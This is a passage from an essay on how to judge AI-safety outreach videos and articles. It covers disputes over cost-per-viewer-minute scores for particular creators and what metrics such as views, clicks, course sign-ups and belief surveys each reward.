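Trazzi then revised the judgements of quality. Abramovitch and Chen had given his YouTube channel a combined quality score of 0.2, a sixtieth of what they gave Miles, even though one of Trazzi's most popular videos was an interview with Miles. Trazzi re-estimated his channel's score at 2.7. He first scored his TikTok videos at 2.0, but halved that when the AI researcher Neel Nanda questioned whether anyone scrolling through TikTok takes in that much.

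Abramovitch stood by the costs. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and valued his time at $2,000 a week, so Abramovitch thought the right figure was $26,000, no matter who had paid. Otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. He welcomed corrections to the data and saw no problem with views bought through advertising, because their price was included in the cost. On quality, he replied that clips from other people's podcasts don't convey a message well, and invited readers to use their own weights.

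He is right about unpaid time. If Trazzi's viewing figures are correct, using a cost of $26,000 instead of $8,000 lowers his score from 389 to about 120, which is still more than six times the original. The reply about advertising is weaker, because the cost includes the money spent but doesn't reflect which viewers the advertisements attract. Nanda said he would be shocked if advertisements reached equally good viewers, and Chen agreed that by default they don't.

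Miles also objected that the estimate overstated his funding about threefold and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that he was at least 12 times as cost-effective as estimated, which would put him above the film in every row of the table. Chen explained that the $1 million included what Miles could have earned elsewhere.

Other critics questioned whether minutes were the right thing to count. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long one, even though the second option produces more viewer minutes. Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok videos came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting under a minute. The commenter lilly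 compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, a number that matters only if fewer people get malaria.

Two funders can still use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the facts, the audience or the message. But the measure is a poor way to rank creators whose scores differ only by a factor of two or three.

### What each measure rewards

A creator who chases views on YouTube will end up serving the people who are easiest to persuade to click. Messinger's team kept testing titles and thumbnails after release and considers this crucial to its success. Such tests identify the title that brings in the most viewing, regardless of who watches. The audience for a film meant for Ines could easily shift towards people who already enjoy films about AI, because they click more readily.

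Views are also the easiest result for organisations to report. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) describes a San Francisco fellowship whose 11 creators made more than 260 pieces in eight weeks and reached an estimated seven million views. One creator's average rose from 20,000 views per video to 200,000. Singh also gives some signs of deeper effects, including communities that gained more than 100 sign-ups in their first week and a student who wrote a thesis because of one creator's videos. But nobody surveyed the viewers, so it isn't clear how many were new to the subject.

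Clicks on a link are closer to action. Trazzi pointed to a video by the channel Siliconversations entirely about emailing politicians. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, produced far fewer. But most people who click were already nearly ready to act, so a creator who chases clicks will spend less and less time explaining the danger to people who doubt it. The emails may not achieve much either. If they worked as well as emails from ControlAI's British subscribers, 2,000 would win over one or two politicians.

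Course sign-ups are a better sign of serious interest, and suit a piece meant to recruit people to the field, but they favour students and others with free evenings. Tomas could understand a video, change his mind and tell his customers about it, but a creator counting sign-ups would miss him because he gets up at three to bake and can't take an evening course. Sign-ups also take time. Abramovitch thinks people often spend one to three years with the ideas before making a big career change, so a creator who counts only this month's sign-ups will underrate the video that first got someone interested.

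Changed beliefs are the most relevant measure for an introduction, and measuring them requires a survey. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, reports that 22% of people in its surveys came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching something and still held that view later. Applying such rates to its whole audience, the group estimates that it has changed 1.8 million minds. That total relies mostly on circulation figures, which the founder admits may be too high. The group also assumes that someone leafing through a newspaper takes in as much as a survey participant who has to answer questions afterwards.

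Creators who judge a piece by how much it changes readers' estimates of the risk could improve their results by avoiding experts, since people who had heard only a little changed their estimates most in Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard. They could improve them further by leaving out doubts, because a reader who learns that experts disagree may lower their estimate, which would count against the piece. It would be better to count how many people can explain the argument and say how uncertain it is, whichever way their estimates move.

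Marta wants residents of a few Ohio districts to contact the committee about its bill, so views from elsewhere don't help her. After the video has circulated among the union branches and churches, she can ask the committee members' offices how many people got in touch. She can also call a dozen viewers and ask them to explain the danger in their own words, as she did with people before writing the script. If 40 people called the committee but hardly any of them can say what an outside tester would look for, the video has helped her bill without explaining it. She might accept that, but those callers may be unable to answer if someone on the committee asks why the tests matter.
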